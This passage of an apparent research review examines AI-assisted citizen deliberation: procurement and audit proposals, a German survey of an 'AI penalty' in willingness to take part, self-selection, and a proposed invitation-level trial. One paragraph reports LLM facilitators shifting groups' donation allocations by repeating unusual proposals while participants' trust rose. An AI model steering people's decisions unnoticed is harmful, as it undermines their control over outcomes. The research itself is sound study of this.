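Weinberg describes a pattern in which an authority with few technical staff writes a loose specification, and the company that wins the contract interprets it generously. The contract may give the authority a right to inspect the algorithm, but officials often waive it or use it badly. Election technology has international monitoring standards, while software for public deliberation has almost none. Weinberg therefore wants governments to hire people who understand AI, require a serious audit before renewing any contract, and pay for open-source platforms. Weinberg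 also wants the law to keep participants' data under the control of the place that held the discussion.

The cases support Weinberg's view that institutions are important. Polis worked technically, but its results mattered only when a ministry wanted to use them. Meta's forum worked well enough for 6,000 people to talk, but nobody outside the company learned what it had changed. The cases give less support to the claim that the technical part is finished. Apart from Meta's forums, the largest were consultations, and Esch needed human facilitators, interpreters and a representative of the software company to help 40 people deliberate.

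Stricter purchasing rules would also make it harder to experiment, which DemocracyNext complains is already difficult under current procedures. A city the size of Esch is also unlikely to employ anyone who can audit an LLM. Shared certification would be a sensible compromise, because one thorough test could serve hundreds of towns. It would have to cover the languages residents speak, since a tool that works well in English may fail in Luxembourgish.

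None of this would oblige an authority to answer the people it consulted. A law could require a council to respond to each recommendation within six months and explain any refusal. Such a law would cost little and would help assemblies that don't use AI just as much.

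## What people say about taking part in AI-run deliberation

People who have tried AI deliberation tools mostly liked them. Users gave good ratings to both Stanford's automated moderator and DeepMind's Habermas Machine. People who have only read about such tools are less enthusiastic.

### The AI penalty

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany in February 2025. The respondents came from the polling company Ipsos's online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each read short descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, drawn at random from twelve that included choosing participants, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. The researchers randomly attributed three of the six to AI and three to humans, so one respondent might read that "AI tools" could summarise the contributions,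 while another read the same sentence about "human moderators".

After each description, respondents rated their interest in joining such a session. They also responded to five statements about its likely quality, such as "I trust this process". When humans did the task, 47.4 per cent were interested in taking part, compared with 40.0 per cent when AI did it. The share who expected good quality, meaning a score above the middle of the scale, was 56.9 per cent with humans and 47.5 per cent with AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this difference the AI penalty. It is modest, at about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality, but very unlikely to be due to chance.

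Respondents were especially wary of AI that processes information and arguments, for example by summarising a discussion. This wariness is a difficulty for plans to scale up assemblies, which rely heavily on summaries. Respondents rated AI about as highly as humans for checking facts, although it is arguably worse at that. Of the 761 people who had little or no interest in at least one of the AI sessions, 45 per cent mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with people.

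The survey compared AI with a human doing the same job. That is a realistic choice for an assembly of 40, but organisers could not find enough human facilitators for an assembly of 100,000, so most people would have to choose between an AI facilitator and not taking part. The researchers did not ask about that choice. Since 40 per cent were interested in taking part even with AI, many people might prefer an AI-run session to none.

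### Who would stay away

The penalty depended on what respondents thought of AI, while their attitude to technology in general made no difference. Someone with average views rated their interest 0.30 points lower on a seven-point scale when AI did the task. According to the researchers' model, the penalty grows to about 0.47 points for people whose concern about AI's risks is one standard deviation above average, and shrinks to 0.13 for those one standard deviation below. People who saw more benefits in AI, or thought it could develop a personality or a sense of humour, also minded it less. Added together, the estimates imply that a person one standard deviation more favourable than average on all three counts would slightly prefer AI.

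Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide" and argue that it cuts across the familiar gaps in education and income, but they have not shown this. Education and income had no significant effect on interest in their survey, but as they point out, saying yes to a hypothetical session requires no commitment. They also acknowledge that they do not know how attitudes to AI are distributed in society. If people with less education are more afraid of AI, the new divide would widen the existing one.

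### More seats, same absentees

Far fewer people accept a real invitation than express interest in a survey. Herne and Grönlund report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that the Finnish trial of automated moderation drew a random sample of 30,000 people, of whom 671, or 2.2 per cent, took part. If AI reduced real acceptances by the same proportion as it reduced stated interest in Germany, organisers would lose about 16 per cent of their volunteers. Sending 19 per cent more invitations could make up the number, but the people put off by AI would still be missing.

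Suppose a city wants software to allocate school places. Half the residents are wary of AI, and 60 per cent of them oppose the plan, compared with 30 per cent of the rest, so 45 per cent of all residents oppose it. With human facilitators, 4 per cent of each group accept the invitation to deliberate. With AI facilitators, only 2 per cent of the wary residents accept, so they make up a third of the volunteers, and opposition among the volunteers is 40 per cent.

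In an assembly of 40, chance alone could easily move that figure by 15 points in either direction, so nobody would notice that it was five points too low. AI might make it affordable to seat 4,000 people. Chance would then move it by only about 1.5 points, but the five-point bias would remain.

Organisers could ask volunteers on the registration form whether they are wary of AI, and set a quota for those who are. But wary people who agreed to join an AI-run assembly would probably be less wary than those who declined, and no lottery can recruit people who always refuse. Tables with human facilitators might attract some of them, but people who distrust AI might then talk mainly to one another.

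Gelauff and colleagues note that online sessions make it easier for carers and people with health problems to attend, but harder for people who lack computer skills or a quiet room. Meeting online could therefore make an assembly more or less representative, and the public seems to care about representativeness. Germann's survey experiment with 1,308 people, *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs*, found that involving a mini-public could make a decision process seem substantially more legitimate, but that even minor biases in its membership mattered.

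### Judging the result from outside

Most residents will never attend an assembly, however large it is, but they will see its recommendations, perhaps with a note that AI helped write them. Such notes tend to lower trust, so an assembly that is honest about using AI may be trusted less. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a paper on research summaries, describes work in which people rated identical texts far more positively when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI". It also cites 13 experiments in which people had less trust in individuals and organisations that disclosed using AI.

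Trust in political decisions does not always fall in this way. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans about decisions on where to build wind farms. Some read about people making the decisions alone, and others about people making them with AI support. Respondents thought the people working alone took slightly more account of citizens' views, but the researchers found no difference in how respondents judged the procedure or its results.

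An assembly is supposed to supply citizens' views, so even a slight loss there could hurt it more than it would hurt a planning office. But the public might give an assembly credit for having citizens in the room. Neither these experiments nor the labelling studies tested recommendations from an assembly.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites an earlier German experiment in which participants considered AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and consistently rejected decisions made by AI alone. This suggests that people would accept AI translation more readily than an AI delegate. The review also mentions a survey of 142 countries that found large regional differences in trust, so the penalty found in Germany may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

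### Why users are happier

Sharoff compares the AI penalty with the Habermas Machine's good ratings and concludes that some groups may refuse AI mediation even if it works better. Self-selection could explain both findings, because people who dislike AI would decline to take part and so never rate it. Volunteers can be unusual. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports that the 72 people who tried a tool for exploring public comments in Ann Arbor and Seattle were civically engaged, and that 49 of the 70 who took a quiz on generative AI got every answer right.

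Even modest self-selection can affect average ratings. In the German survey, about 7 of every 47 people who would have joined a human-run session would not have joined an AI-run one. If those seven would have rated the session two points lower than the other 40, leaving them out raises the average by 0.3 points, about as much as AI lowered expected quality.

Another possibility is that people expect little of AI and change their minds after encountering it. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a research project on online arguments, showed people identical facilitator messages labelled as written by either an AI or a human. People rated the AI as less warm and less competent, but those who had seen the AI facilitator were much less averse to it than those who had not. However, they had only read its messages, and a live trial is still under way.

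Other evidence for this explanation is weak. Germans who used AI more were slightly less put off by AI-run sessions, but they did not expect better quality from them. *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019) reports an experiment from before LLMs in which 36 of the 48 people with an automated mediator took it for a person. Satisfaction did not differ between people who thought they had a human mediator and those who thought they had a computer, but only 18 of all 96 participants thought they had a computer, too few to reveal a modest effect.

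Ratings may also measure how comfortable a discussion felt rather than how good it was. The best evidence for this is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind study. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money between charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. In the larger of two experiments, 675 people each took part in one discussion without a facilitator and two with different AI facilitators.

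Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, and in 196 comments they praised a facilitator for including everyone. But groups with a facilitator did not share the conversation more equally than groups without one, and their members wrote slightly fewer messages. The facilitators also did not significantly increase agreement, although most groups already agreed so closely that there was little room to improve.

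The facilitators affected where the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 3.8 percentage points less with one facilitator and 5.5 points less with the other. In the transcripts, the AI appears to have given unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. Participants reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the AI was shifting the result.

Residents of Kirklees, in the north of England, may have written better proposals with a chatbot's help, but their satisfaction ratings hardly differed from those of residents without one. *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) compared a group of 14 residents with a group of 15 who could also put questions to a chatbot through their facilitators. Satisfaction was 5.4 out of 6 without the chatbot and 5.5 with it. Two council officers and a researcher, who did not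 know which group had written which proposals, scored the chatbot group's about 37 per cent higher.

The organisers did not assign people to the groups at random, and all 42 proposals came from six tables, so a few well-informed members could account for much of that difference. Some people in the chatbot group rated their knowledge of climate change lower at the end than at the start. They may have learned how much they did not know, but the facilitators worried that these participants had come to trust their own experience less.

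### A trial that starts with the invitation

To separate the three explanations, organisers would have to randomly invite half of a large random sample to an assembly with AI facilitators and the other half to one with human facilitators, for the same pay and hours. The difference in acceptance rates would measure the AI penalty in what people do. Organisers would then offer extra money to a random selection of those who had turned down the AI version. Everyone who came would rate the assembly before and after it, and judges would score each group's discussion and proposals without knowing which kind of facilitator it had.

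| Explanation | Ratings from people who first refused | Judges' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Stay low after they take part | Could be high or low |
| Experience corrects low expectations | Rise close to the volunteers' ratings | As good as the ratings suggest |
| Ratings measure comfort | Could rise or stay low | Do not follow the ratings |

More than one explanation could be true, and some people would refuse whatever they were offered. The trial would also have to be large. If 30,000 invitations went out and the Finnish acceptance rate held, about 335 people would accept the human version. About 283 would accept the AI version if the German penalty carried over. A trial of that size would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the difference. Raising the chance to 80 per cent would take about 53,000 invitations.

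Current experiments randomise people after recruiting them. The Finnish trial, for example, assigned its recruits to a type of moderator. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, describe a 2026 experiment with about 400 Finnish students that varied whether AI helped them to learn and whether it helped to combine their views. These designs are good for testing how a tool affects the people who use it, but they cannot show who would have declined to take part.

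### Accepting a procedure

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a display that let people explore others' positions on policies such as a $30 minimum wage and hear recordings of the experiences behind them. All 181 participants saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only whether people accept a procedure, and they can accept one that gives them little power.

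Helping the losing side understand the winners is worthwhile, but the display gave the losers no more influence over the decision. A government could use the same display to win acceptance for a decision it had made before asking anyone.

The answer also depends on which questions the survey includes. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which descriptions of beneficial uses of AI increased people's trust in government but reduced their sense of control over it. If the survey had covered only trust, the result would have looked like a success. To find out whether members of an assembly had any control, and not just a sense of it, a researcher would have to check whether they could change the question, overrule the facilitator and reject the draft.
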